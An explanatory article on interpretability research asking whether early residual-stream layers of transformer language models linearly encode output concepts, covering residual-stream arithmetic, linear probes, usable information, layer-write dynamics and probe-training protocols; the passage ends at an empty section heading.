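# Whether early-layer residual stream activations linearly encode output concepts in transformers

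## What does it mean for an early layer to encode an output concept?

A transformer language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or word fragment. It has layers, usually a few dozen, and each layer updates a list of numbers for every token in the text. Given the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a capable model predicts "basketball". Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of such networks, want to know how early the answer can be recognised in those numbers. In particular, they ask whether a weighted sum of the numbers after only a few layers can distinguish Jordan from a baseball player. If it can, people tend to say that the early layers "encode" the sport. That word covers several claims of very different strength, and most of the confusion comes from treating them as the same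 claim.

### From text to answer

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Michael" and "Jordan" are common enough to be one token each, but the tokenizer splits rarer names into several. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva et al., 2023) gives the example of the sprinter Pietro Mennea, whose name becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". The model then looks up each token in an embedding matrix, a table with one vector per vocabulary entry. These vectors are the layer-0 activations. The vector for "Jordan" is the same whatever first name comes before it, apart from position information that some models add.

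From here on, each token position has a running total called the residual stream, a vector with hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in the largest. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and the layers affect one another only through it. Each layer has two sublayers, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Each sublayer computes a vector, called a write, and adds it to the stream.

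Attention sublayers move information between positions, and MLP sublayers transform the information at each position. Each of the several heads in an attention sublayer compares the stream at a given position with itself and with the streams at all earlier positions. The head turns these comparisons into weights that sum to one, then writes a weighted average of linearly transformed streams. An MLP sublayer processes each position separately. It multiplies the stream by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the product back to the stream (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*).

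Most current models also normalize the vector before each sublayer reads it. LayerNorm, the older method, subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned rescaling; RMSNorm leaves out the subtraction. Normalization changes only the copy that the sublayer reads, not the running total.

After the last layer, the model normalizes the vector at the last position once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which yields one score, or logit, per vocabulary token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. In the running example, the last position is the word "of", and "basketball" should get the highest probability. Before the final normalization, the vector there is the sum of the original embedding and every write made at that position, so an early activation is a partial sum of the same terms.

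### Output concepts, early layers and linear probes

An output concept is a property that the model's eventual output expresses or depends on. For the prompt above, Jordan's sport is an output concept but his birthplace is not, although the same activations may well encode it. Labels can record either the sport an athlete really plays or the sport the model will name, and these differ whenever the model is wrong. Geva and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping only queries that the model completes correctly, about 1,200 for each of the two models they study.

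"Early" here means roughly the first third of the network, which is up to layer 16 in the 48-layer version of GPT-2 and up to layer 9 in the 28-layer GPT-J. This cut-off is a convention with some empirical support. The Anthropic paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* estimates which words intermediate activations make the model more likely to produce later, and reports that the results are noisy and mostly uninterpretable in about the first third of the layers. But this is a general-purpose method, and a classifier trained for a specific concept could still succeed where it fails.

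A linear probe is a classifier that uses weighted sums of a layer's activations. To train one, researchers run the model on many athletes' names, store the activation vector x from one layer at one position, and fit weights w and a constant b so that w·x + b is positive for basketball players and negative for baseball players. With more than two sports, the probe uses one weighted sum per sport. They then test the probe on athletes not used in training. A concept is linearly readable at a layer if the probe predicts it well above suitable baselines on these held-out athletes. Using only weighted sums keeps the probe simple and also matches how the model reads the stream, since every attention head and MLP neuron starts by taking weighted sums of the (normalized) stream. A later sublayer could therefore pick out in a single step whatever a linear probe can.

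### Present, linearly readable, used

The weakest of the three claims is that the information is present, meaning that someone with the activations, unlimited computing power and unlimited background knowledge could work out the sport. A stronger claim is that the information is linearly readable, meaning that a weighted sum of the activations is enough to identify the sport. The third claim is that the model uses the information in later computation. If it does, changing only the part of Jordan's activations that encodes his sport to match a baseball player's should switch the model's answer to "baseball".

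*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the second claim from the third, calling them representation formation and representation use. It argues that neither is well defined until one specifies the model, the location in it, the feature and the set of inputs. By its definitions, a feature is linearly represented at a location if some linear map of the activations predicts it with an average error below a stated tolerance, and the model uses the feature if a specified intervention there produces the corresponding change in output. Held-out probe accuracy is evidence that a feature is linearly represented, but only an intervention can provide evidence that the model uses it.

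A probe's accuracy can be a misleading guide to whether the model uses the information the probe decodes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes an earlier technique, amnesic probing, in which researchers delete from the activations whatever a probe relies on and observe how the model's behaviour changes. The probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the deletion mattered. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tests whether linear maps recover the category that a word falls under, and whether the directions found this way control the model's word predictions. Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B scored relatively high on both tests, but Qwen3 14B often had reasonable accuracy and a weak causal effect.

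Conversely, a failed linear probe does not show that the information is missing. The network may depend on information stored in a form that no single weighted sum can recover. Lee and colleagues cite a study in which a nonlinear probe recovered grammatical structure more accurately than comparable linear ones in several languages.

### Why presence is nearly trivial

Nothing new about the prompt enters the network after layer 0. The parameters are the same for every prompt, so a run on "Michael Jordan" differs from a run on "Babe Ruth" only because the sequence of embeddings differs. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition that the residual stream is the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions. The streams at all positions in any one layer therefore determine everything that comes after.

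The layer 3 activations, taken across all positions, always contain enough information to recover the sport that the model will name. Running the remaining layers on them and picking the token with the highest score is a form of decoding, though a very nonlinear one. It always agrees with the model because it is the rest of the model's own computation. The same is true at layer 0.

The argument needs a further step for the athlete's real sport, since the model may get it wrong. Applying a function to a variable cannot increase the information it holds about anything else, a theorem of information theory called the data-processing inequality. Each layer is a function of the one before, so no layer can hold more information about the sport than the embeddings do. Each layer also holds no less, provided that different prompts never produce identical activations. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues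 (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, treated this condition as a mild assumption and concluded that the activations of BERT, an early transformer, carry exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved the assumption for GPT-type models. With random initialization and ordinary gradient training, two different prompts produce different last-token vectors with probability one, and the result extends to the full set of activations at any layer. Exceptions have to be constructed deliberately, for instance by giving two vocabulary entries the same embedding. They also compared the last-token activations of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no two alike in any model at any layer they examined. Their algorithm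 reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without error from GPT-2 Small's activations at a single layer.

In that experiment, the closest pair of prompts in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart after layer 1, 0.129 apart halfway through and 0.620 apart at the end. Even a gap of 0.001 in a space of thousands of dimensions is enough in principle to identify a prompt, but it is no reason to expect a flat boundary to separate basketball players from baseball players.

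All this is consistent with the common finding that MLP sublayers supply facts, such as the fact that Jordan plays basketball. The model's parameters store that fact. In the theorem's sense, the activations contain information about the sport as long as they identify the athlete the prompt names, because a decoder with its own list of athletes could then look up the sport. A layer that "adds" the fact does that lookup and writes the result in a convenient form.

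Pimentel and colleagues argued that if probes measure information, researchers should always pick the most powerful probe they can train, and that probing reveals something about language but nothing about the network. They allowed that "ease of extraction" might be a better target but knew of no settled way to measure it. In *Conditional probing* (2021), Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues replied that estimating this kind of information was never the goal. An encrypted document and its plain text carry the same information about the document's topic, but a reader without the key can use only the plain text. Hewitt and colleagues adopted a measure from *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020), which starts by fixing a family of permitted decoders, such as all linear classifiers. Usable information is how much the representation lowers the best prediction error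 that family can reach, measured in bits. Unlike ordinary information, it can increase from one layer to the next. Hewitt and colleagues' argument is stronger for questions about layers, because a measure with the same value at every layer cannot be used to find where a change happens.

### A four-name example

Suppose there are only two first names and two last names, and all four combinations occur equally often. Let a be a bit for the first name and b a bit for the last name. The sport follows an exclusive-or rule, so a player plays basketball if exactly one of a and b equals 1.

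| Name | a | b | ab | a + b − 2ab | Sport |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Reed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | baseball |
| Alex Cole | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | basketball |
| Sam Reed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | basketball |
| Sam Cole | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | baseball |

The two bits determine the sport, so they contain the information about it. Suppose a linear classifier outputs "basketball" when pa + qb + c is positive. Classifying Sam Reed and Alex Cole correctly requires p + c > 0 and q + c > 0, which add up to p + q + 2c > 0. Classifying Alex Reed and Sam Cole correctly requires c ≤ 0 and p + q + c ≤ 0, which add up to p + q + 2c ≤ 0. No choice of p, q and c satisfies both, so a linear classifier can get at most three of the four names right. If it must output probabilities, it does best by giving each sport 50% for every name. The two bits therefore hold one bit of ordinary information about the sport but zero bits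 of linearly usable information.

If we add the product ab as a feature, the sum a + b − 2ab equals 1 for both basketball players and 0 for both baseball players, so a threshold at one half classifies all four names correctly. The product adds no new information, since it can be computed from a and b, but it raises the linearly usable information from zero bits to one. A single MLP neuron can compute ab by outputting a + b − 1 when that is positive and zero otherwise.

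The contradiction above holds in any number of dimensions if the activation is simply the sum of a first-name vector and a last-name vector. Any weighted sum of the activation's entries is then a score for the first name plus a score for the last name. Real athletes' names seldom include all four pairings of two first names with two last names, so a probe can partly succeed by scoring the names separately.

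A similar pattern occurs in a trained network. In their survey, Lee and colleagues describe an experiment by Neel Nanda and co-authors on a model that had learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Linear probes for whether a disc was black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy. Probes for whether the disc belonged to the player about to move reached 99% in a middle layer (the fourth of seven, by the survey's count). A disc's colour follows from whose disc it is and whose turn it is, by this kind of exclusive-or rule, so the model encoded both colour and ownership, but only ownership was linearly readable.

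### Why the token position matters

In the four-name example, the first-name position starts with bit a. At layer 0, the last-name position holds only bit b, which alone gives no information about the sport. An attention head then copies a to the last-name position, so the sport can be determined from the activation there, but it is not yet linearly readable. It becomes linearly readable once the MLP writes the product of a and b. The sport never becomes readable at the first-name position, because attention in these models cannot move information from later positions to earlier ones.

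For this reason, most studies of names probe the final name token, the first position that can draw on the whole name. Another option is to probe the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. In the running example, that token is "of". At layer 0 it has the same vector for every athlete, so a probe there can do no better than chance. One layer later, attention can already have moved some information about the name to that position, and the collision tests suggest that this information identifies the whole prompt. However, a probe can generally read the sport there only at much later layers.

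Geva and colleagues tested which layers carry out this transfer. They blocked attention from the last position to the subject tokens (here, the athlete's name) over windows of nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. In the middle-to-upper layers, this cut the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words of the prompt cut it by 35–45%, and the critical layers were earlier. They also converted activations into lists of their 50 highest-scoring vocabulary tokens and counted how many were related to the subject. At the last subject token, this share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, and in the intermediate and upper layers it was well above the share at the last prompt token. These lists are not linear probes, so the comparison is indirect evidence about linear readability, but it is consistent with the model gathering facts about the athlete at the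 name and moving the relevant one to the last position in later layers. Before that happens, a probe at "Jordan" can succeed while a probe at "of", in the same layer of the same run, fails.

The size of the gap depends on the concept. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes on all layers together to identify the source of the knowledge behind a model's answer. On the last token of the entity's name, the probe weights peaked at layer 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and at layer 18 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B. On the first token of the answer, they peaked later, at layers 16, 19 and 21 respectively. For this concept, changing the token position shifts the peak by two to five layers, and none of the peaks falls in the first third of the network.

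## Why is an early activation a noisier partial sum of the final one?

The residual stream at a token position is a running total, so simple arithmetic relates an early activation to the final one. Let h(0) be the token's embedding, h(l) the stream after layer l, and u(l) what layer l adds, which is its attention write plus its MLP write. Then h(1) = h(0) + u(1), h(2) = h(1) + u(2), and so on up to the last layer, L. Substituting each line into the next gives

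h(L) = h(l) + u(l+1) + u(l+2) + … + u(L).

The final activation is the early one plus every later write. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) and *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) both write the output this way and note that the logit lens, which applies the model's final readout to h(l), amounts to setting the later writes to zero. The equation holds whether the MLP reads the stream after attention has written to it, as in most models, or both sublayers read the same stream and the model adds both results, as *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) explains for the Pythia models.

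### What an early reading lacks

Take a fixed concept direction w along which basketball players score high and baseball players low. Multiplying both sides of the equation by w gives

w·h(L) = w·h(l) + w·u(l+1) + … + w·u(L).

A reading at layer l lacks the later terms. If those terms had the same total for every athlete, a different threshold would make up for their absence. Leaving them out therefore matters only to the extent that their total varies between athletes.

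The average reading for basketball players minus the average for baseball players gives a gap that adds up exactly across layers, and each layer can widen it, narrow it or leave it unchanged. The spread of readings within each sport does not simply add up across layers, because the variance of a sum depends on the covariances between its terms as well as on their variances. How well a threshold separates the two sports depends on the ratio of the gap to the spread. An early activation is "noisier" than the final one if its ratio is lower, which the equation does not guarantee.

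This is especially doubtful at the final name token, because the last layers at "Jordan" prepare a prediction of the next word, "plays", and knowing the sport helps little with that. Those layers may add spread without widening the gap, in which case the sport would be easiest to read somewhere in the middle of the network.

### A constructed example

Suppose that the embedding contains no information about the sport and that each layer adds 0.5 along w for a basketball player and −0.5 for a baseball player. Each layer also adds a random amount, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A real forward pass isn't random, so this amount stands for everything about the name and the prompt that shifts the reading but is unrelated to the sport.

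After l layers the signal is ±0.5l. The noise is independent across layers, so its variances add to l and its standard deviation is √l. A threshold at zero therefore classifies an athlete correctly with probability Φ(0.5l/√l) = Φ(0.5√l), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The right-hand columns of the table differ only in assuming that the layers add nothing about the sport until layer 5.

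| Layers so far | Noise (s.d.) | Signal, written from layer 1 | Accuracy | Signal, written from layer 5 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | ±0.5 | 69% | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 2.0 | ±2.0 | 84% | 0 | 50% |
| 5 | 2.2 | ±2.5 | 87% | ±0.5 | 59% |
| 8 | 2.8 | ±4.0 | 92% | ±2.0 | 76% |
| 16 | 4.0 | ±8.0 | 98% | ±6.0 | 93% |

The signal is sixteen times larger after layer 16 than after layer 1, while the noise is only four times larger, so accuracy rises even though the early activation has less noise in absolute terms. The noise from layer 1 remains in the total, but it counts for much less as one of sixteen independent terms.

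Accuracy would improve much less with depth if the noise were correlated across layers, rather than independent as assumed here. Such a correlation could arise if the same irrelevant fact about an athlete pushed every layer's write in the same direction. If the noise in any two layers has a correlation of 0.25 and the signal starts at layer 1, accuracy still begins at 69%, but it reaches only 82% after 16 layers and can never exceed 84%, however many layers follow.

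### Missing evidence, interference and a change of direction

A weak early reading along w can have three quite different causes, and people call all of them noise.

An early activation may not contain the evidence yet. In the right-hand columns of the table, layers 1 to 4 contain nothing about the sport, so a linear probe couldn't beat chance with any direction or any amount of training data. Real names are usually less clear-cut. As in the four-name example, the stream may already identify the athlete without containing the sport in a form that a weighted sum can recover.

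Interference means that the stream encodes the sport, but other features overlap with it. If a model represents more features than the stream has dimensions (superposition), their directions cannot all be at right angles, and a reading along w picks up some of the other features. For example, suppose a stream has two entries. The first is the sport (+1 or −1) plus the athlete's fame, and the second is the fame alone, which varies with a standard deviation of 2. Reading only the first entry gives 69% accuracy, while subtracting the second entry from the first gives 100%. A trained probe can find that subtraction if it has enough examples, so interference along one direction need not limit the best probe at that layer.

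Finally, the model may store the concept along a different direction in early layers. If the sport sits in the second entry early on and in the first entry later, reading the first entry is useless in the early layer, but a probe trained on that layer succeeds completely. Belrose and colleagues found indirect evidence of such changes in Pythia 12B. They compared the layers' covariance matrices, which record how much each pair of the stream's entries varies together. After they removed two extreme dimensions that appear at layer 4 of 36 and dominated the comparison, the matrices grew steadily less alike as the number of layers between them increased, and the final layer's matrix often differed sharply from the ones before it. Belrose and colleagues take this as a sign that the model may represent the same features differently at different layers. But a covariance matrix summarises everything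 in the stream, so it would also change if each feature kept its direction and only the mixture of features changed. The result therefore does not show that any particular concept changed direction.

The constructed example keeps w fixed, so it cannot distinguish these cases. Training a new probe at every layer corrects for a change of direction and, with enough data, for much of the interference, but it cannot add evidence that is missing from the activation.

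### How the stream grows

If every layer added a vector of length 1 in an independent random direction, the squared lengths would add, and the stream would have length √L after L layers. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) derives this and notes that the next layer could overwrite the total only with a write that is also about √L long. Writes that point the same way as the stream make it grow faster, and only writes that systematically oppose it prevent growth. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) observes that early in training, when layer outputs point roughly along the original embedding, the length can grow in proportion to the number of layers.

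In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the length of the residual stream grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, or almost fivefold in total. If the layers' writes were independent and equal in size, the stream would grow less than threefold over the same range, so the later writes must be larger, or better aligned with the stream, than this simple model assumes. In some Pythia and GPT-Neo models, however, the length falls in later layers.

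Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, explain why growth of the residual stream weakens later layers. Before training, normalization gives all writes about the same expected size, while the stream they are added to keeps growing. Training could compensate by enlarging the later layers' weights, but weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, discourages this. They measured the size of the writes relative to the stream in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, on ten school-level maths problems. It stayed fairly constant through the first half of the network, dropped sharply near the middle, especially for attention, and rose again only in the last few layers. The 8B and 405B versions behaved similarly. In the Qwen 3 models the later writes shrank less, and in the 32B model the early layers mattered less than the late ones.

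In the Llama models, the first third of the network is within the range of layers that change the residual stream most. After layer 20 of 80, many large writes and a long tail of small ones are still to come. In the constructed example, every write is the same size, so each is a smaller fraction of the running total than the one before, and this fraction does not drop suddenly halfway through the network.

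### Which way the writes point

Csordás and colleagues also measured the cosine between each layer's contribution and the residual stream it is added to. A cosine near zero suggests that the layer adds new content. When the cosine is positive, the layer strengthens what is already there, and when it is negative, the layer erases part of it. In Llama 3.1 70B, the cosine was near zero at the first layer, mostly positive over the next stretch of layers, and then largely negative until near the middle of the network, where it became positive.

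*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) located that change of sign in twelve models of the Qwen2.5 family with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, using three sets of test questions. The change came between 43% and 75% of the way through the network, and at 56% or later in 35 of the 36 measurements. In the 64-layer Qwen2.5-32B, it came at layer 43 or 46. Erasure is therefore common in the first half of these models and continues well past the layers usually called "early".

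These averages do not show which features a layer adds or erases. A write whose cosine with the stream is −0.2 still has a component perpendicular to the stream that is 98% as long as the whole write. Csordás and colleagues make the related point that when a layer erases old features and adds new ones in the same write, the new ones do not show up in the cosine. The component encoding an athlete's sport could grow steadily while the stream loses other features.

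Addition alone also makes activations from different layers similar. If the layers' writes are independent and equal in size, the cosine between h(l) and h(L) is √(l/L). This is 0.58 a third of the way through the network, even though the remaining two thirds add unrelated vectors. Neighbouring layers are more similar still, and *Write Back the Δ* (2026) reports that adjacent streams are highly similar while the changes between them accumulate with depth. High similarity between an early and a late layer is therefore poor evidence that the early one contains the output concept.

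Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, calculated how much similarity between layers to expect from addition alone. They measured the similarity of every pair of layers over 10,000 text passages and converted the scores into an effective number of distinct layers. For a network with L layers, this number is L if the streams are all unrelated and 1 if they are all equivalent. If the layers' writes are completely unrelated to one another, it is 2L/(L+1), which is below 2 at any depth. Fifteen of the sixteen language models they tested fell 20–44% below that value, mainly because real writes are correlated. The exception, Gemma-3-12b, was in line with the others after they corrected for a few unusually large vectors.

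So the assumption of independent noise is wrong for real models, but we can't tell from this measurement whether the correlated part is noise or signal, because layers that repeatedly add evidence for "basketball" also produce correlated writes. Gahtan and colleagues also found that actual streams are more diverse than a simple model with the same write sizes and average similarities would predict.

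### Writes that undo earlier writes

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) most directly challenge the picture of steady accumulation in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. They compared the contributions of different layers, averaging over about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the contributions of adjacent layers pointed in partly opposite directions, with a typical cosine between −0.15 and −0.3 and a low of about −0.4. The effect was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers, and the contributions of layers further apart were mostly orthogonal or positively aligned. GPT-2 and Phi did not show the pattern, so results from GPT-2 may be a poor guide here.

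This does not contradict the correlations that Gahtan and colleagues report. Their similarity score runs from 0 to 1 and does not change when the whole space is rotated, so a write and its exact reversal count as identical.

Patrawala and colleagues rescaled one layer's contribution before the next layer read the stream. Doubling it made the next layer oppose it more strongly, and the response was close to linear over the range they tried, so the second layer depends on what the first one wrote. They then approximated the second layer by a linear map around its actual input and examined the directions in which the first layer had written most. The second layer cancelled changes along some of these directions almost one for one and increased changes along the others by about half.

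Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer writes several candidate features and the next layer, which has more context, removes the wrong ones. For example, at the token "202" at the end of "1,808,202", one layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might delete all but "million". They did not test this explanation directly.

The effect on a probe depends on what the next layer cancels. If two adjacent contributions have the same length and a cosine of −0.2, the second removes a fifth of the first. If the sport and everything else shrink by the same fraction, the ratio of gap to spread stays the same. If the model deletes mostly irrelevant candidates, the ratio improves, and the early reading was literally noisy. But the model could also delete the concept itself. In a 32-layer model, layer 6 might write "baseball" as one possibility and layer 7 might remove it.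 A probe at layer 6 would then correctly detect "baseball" in the activation but be wrong about the model's answer.

### Normalization and sudden lookups

The partial-sum equation describes the raw stream, but every sublayer reads a normalized copy. RMSNorm divides the whole vector by a number proportional to its length. This cannot change the sign of a reading, so a threshold at zero classifies it the same way as before, but other thresholds may not. Suppose two streams of lengths 10 and 30 both have a reading of 3 along w. After division by length, the readings are 0.3 and 0.1, and a threshold of 0.2 separates them. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* points out that streams at different tokens differ in length and that normalization discards the difference. A layer can match the size of its write to the stream only on average, so the write is too large for some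 tokens and too small for others.

As the residual stream grows in length, whatever the model wrote early also becomes a smaller share of it. If a vector enters the stream of GPT-2 XL at layer 5 and no later layer changes it, its share of the total length falls to about a fifth of the original by layer 41. A probe trained at layer 41 can compensate with larger weights, provided the spread along that direction has not grown as well. Later sublayers also need larger weights to compensate.

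A lookup also doesn't build up its answer steadily. In the four-name example, the sport becomes readable only when an MLP writes the product of the two bits, with no partial signal beforehand. Recalling an athlete's sport from a name involves lookups of this kind spread over several layers, so the curve for a real name may lie anywhere between a sudden jump and a steady rise.

### A sum of writes but not a linear function

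In a note titled *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, John Hewitt, a co-author of the conditional-probing paper, argues that what is true of h(l) need not carry over to h(L) in a predictable way, even though the stream is a sum of writes, each with a weight of one. (His formula leaves out the embedding, which doesn't affect the argument.) If we add a vector v to the stream at layer l, the final activation doesn't simply change by v, or by some simple function of v, because every later write changes as well. The MLPs and the normalization are nonlinear, and attention brings in material from other positions. The equation still holds after the change, but the later writes in it are different.

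Hewitt adds that networks without residual connections have the same kind of linearity, because their latest activation is also a weighted sum of all layer outputs, with a weight of one on the last and zero on the rest. If this counts as linearity, then every neural network has it. He also rejects the idea that sublayers "read linearly" in any strong sense, since a linear first step doesn't make a nonlinear function any more linear. He advises judging methods such as the logit lens by their results rather than justifying them by the architecture.

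The objection is correct, and it applies most to early layers. Csordás and colleagues skipped single layers of Llama 3.1 70B and measured how much the contributions of later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the first half changed them considerably, whereas skipping one in the second half changed them little, though it still affected the output. In the second half of that model, the remaining layers' contributions are nearly fixed terms that could be added in any order, while in the first third they depend heavily on the activation a probe would read.

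The equation and the layer-by-layer account of the gap between the two sports are still exact for any single run, though they describe what happened and do not predict what would happen after an intervention. Transformers also still differ from the networks without residual connections in Hewitt's comparison, because a transformer's early activation is itself a term in the final sum, with a weight of one, and stays there unless later writes cancel it. *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* (Lys, Gripon and colleagues, 2026) measured how long the first term, the embedding, remains prominent. In the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B, the stream resembled the embedding of the current token more than that of the next token until about layer 17. Much of an early activation at "Jordan" may therefore still be the embedding of "Jordan". That does not rule out a readable sport in the same vector, since the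 measurement compares the current and next tokens, here "Jordan" and "plays", and neither names a sport.

Linear probing is still valid too, because a probe trained at layer 5 depends only on how the activations at layer 5 are arranged, not on linearity between layers. But Hewitt's argument removes any guarantee that the same direction will work at layer 25, or that the model will use it as the probe does.

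The best linear probe can improve with depth only if the layers in between transform the activation nonlinearly or bring in information from other tokens. Suppose instead that every layer after l were a linear function of the stream at its own position. Then h(L) would equal Mh(l) for some matrix M, and the final reading w·h(L) would equal v·h(l), where v = Mᵀw. A probe at layer l with weights v would reproduce the final reading exactly, so with enough training data the best early probe would be at least as accurate as the best final one.

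## How is a linear probe trained and checked on one layer?

Real experiments rarely have as much training data as that argument assumes. An activation often has more entries than there are labelled names, so a probe can score well or badly for reasons that have little to do with what the layer encodes. Much of the standard procedure is meant to rule out those reasons.

### From names to a test score

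Researchers first choose a set of entities and label each one. For example, they might choose 2,000 athletes, half of them basketball players and half baseball players, so that a probe that ignores the activations scores 50%. They then record the residual stream for each name, usually at the final name token. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023) recorded it at every layer of Llama-2 models to probe for the locations of places and the dates of people and events. For each layer, n names with d entries per activation give a table of n rows and d columns.

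The next step is to set some athletes aside for testing, and all prompts about the same athlete must stay in the same set. "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and "Michael Jordan was born in" produce the same activation at "Jordan", because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. If one prompt is in the training set and the other is in the test set, a probe that has merely memorized Jordan can classify the test example correctly. *Inside-Out* (2025), which trained probes to distinguish correct from incorrect answers to factual questions, filtered its training questions so that they shared no facts with the test set.

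Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use a typical modern protocol in *RAPTOR*. They split the examples into training (about 64%), validation (16%) and test (20%) sets. They compute the mean and standard deviation of each activation entry on the training set alone, then use them to rescale all activations. Using only the training set keeps information about the test examples out of training, and rescaling stops a few entries with very large variance from dominating the fit. They train probes with several settings, keep the one that does best on the validation set, refit it on the training and validation sets together, and score it on the test set. They do this separately for every layer and repeat everything with five random splits.

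### Three ways to choose the weights

Logistic regression turns the weighted sum into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b)), that the athlete plays basketball. Let y be +1 for basketball players and −1 for baseball players. Training finds the w and b that minimize

average of log(1 + e^−y(w·x + b)) + (λ/2)‖w‖².

The first term is large when the probe is confidently wrong. The second penalizes large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A flat boundary may separate the training athletes perfectly. Without the penalty, scaling up w and b would then keep lowering the loss, and training would never converge. Gao and colleagues found that a flat boundary can often separate labelled activations almost perfectly.

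Ridge regression suits numerical labels such as a latitude or a birth year. If A is the table of activations and Y the column of labels, it minimizes ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖², and the solution is

W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY.

The usual score is R², the share of the labels' variance that the probe predicts on held-out examples.

A linear probe trained by regression can miss a category that is linearly readable. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave the 26-layer Gemma 2 2B addition problems such as "327+471" and probed for the first digit of the answer. A regression probe that rounded one weighted sum to the nearest digit did poorly at every layer. Logistic regression, which is also linear but uses a separate weighted sum for each digit, reached about 92% in the last few layers. The activations for the digits lay roughly on a circle, and no single weighted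 sum increases steadily all the way round a circle.

The third method needs no optimization. If m₁ is the average activation of the basketball players and m₀ that of the baseball players, the difference-of-means probe uses

w = m₁ − m₀ and b = −w·(m₁ + m₀)/2,

which puts the threshold halfway between the two averages.

Logistic regression and difference of means can give quite different directions. In the earlier two-entry stream, where fame interferes with the sport, the two sports' averages differ only in the first entry, so difference of means uses only that entry. Logistic regression can learn to subtract the fame. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), a study of true and false statements, treats this behaviour as a weakness, because logistic regression cancels an overlapping feature by tilting its weights away from the direction along which the model encodes the concept. This matters to anyone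 who wants to intervene along that direction.

The tilt is an advantage for measuring readability. *The Geometry of Truth* found difference of means and logistic probes about equally accurate, but Gao and colleagues found a gap across six models and six datasets. Difference of means scored about 4 percentage points below their tuned logistic probe at the best layer and 7 points below on average over layers. The difference-of-means directions were more stable, however, when they left out a random fifth of the examples.

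### The athlete's real sport or the model's answer

A probe that accurately predicts the athletes' real sports may not accurately predict the sports the model names. If there are two sports and the model names the right one for 80% of the athletes, a probe that always predicts the real sport will match the model's answers only 80% of the time.

Sun and colleagues trained probes on the same activations to predict either the digit the model gave or the true digit. Their 800 sums were balanced between ones the model got right and ones it got wrong, so the two labels often disagreed. In the last layers, probes recovered either digit with more than 90% accuracy. Using only the true digit would not have shown whether the activations also encoded the answer the model was about to give.

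Labels taken from the model's behaviour fit the definition of an output concept more closely. In *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) gave Llama3-8B passages that contradicted what it had learned in training. They labelled each example by whether the model's answer followed the passage or its own knowledge, then probed for that label at the final position.

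Many researchers avoid the choice by keeping only the items the model gets right, as Geva and colleagues did, so that both labels agree. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) filters its data this way to separate a probe's ability to detect a concept from the model's factual accuracy. Its filter keeps cases where the model barely preferred the right answer, and the paper suggests that requiring a minimum margin would give a cleaner set.

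Filtering probably raises probe accuracy, because it removes mostly obscure athletes. The result then applies only to athletes whose sport the model names correctly. Filtering can also make a probe succeed for the wrong reason. If a model answers "basketball" by default for obscure names, the filter removes obscure baseball players and keeps obscure basketball players. A probe that detects only fame will then beat 50%, even if the researchers afterwards make the two groups equal in size. One remedy is to match the groups on fame as well. *Fresh in memory* (2025) probed for how recently a model had learned something, and similarly balanced its two classes on activation statistics, such as the vector's length, and on statistics of the model's output.

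Careless labelling can also create a signal. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's written conclusions were correct. Labels assigned by keyword matching depended partly on how the answer looked, so anything that tracked its appearance could predict them. When two AI judges labelled the answers instead, the share counted as correct fell from 15.7% to 5.5%, and which predictors worked changed.

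### Thousands of dimensions, few examples

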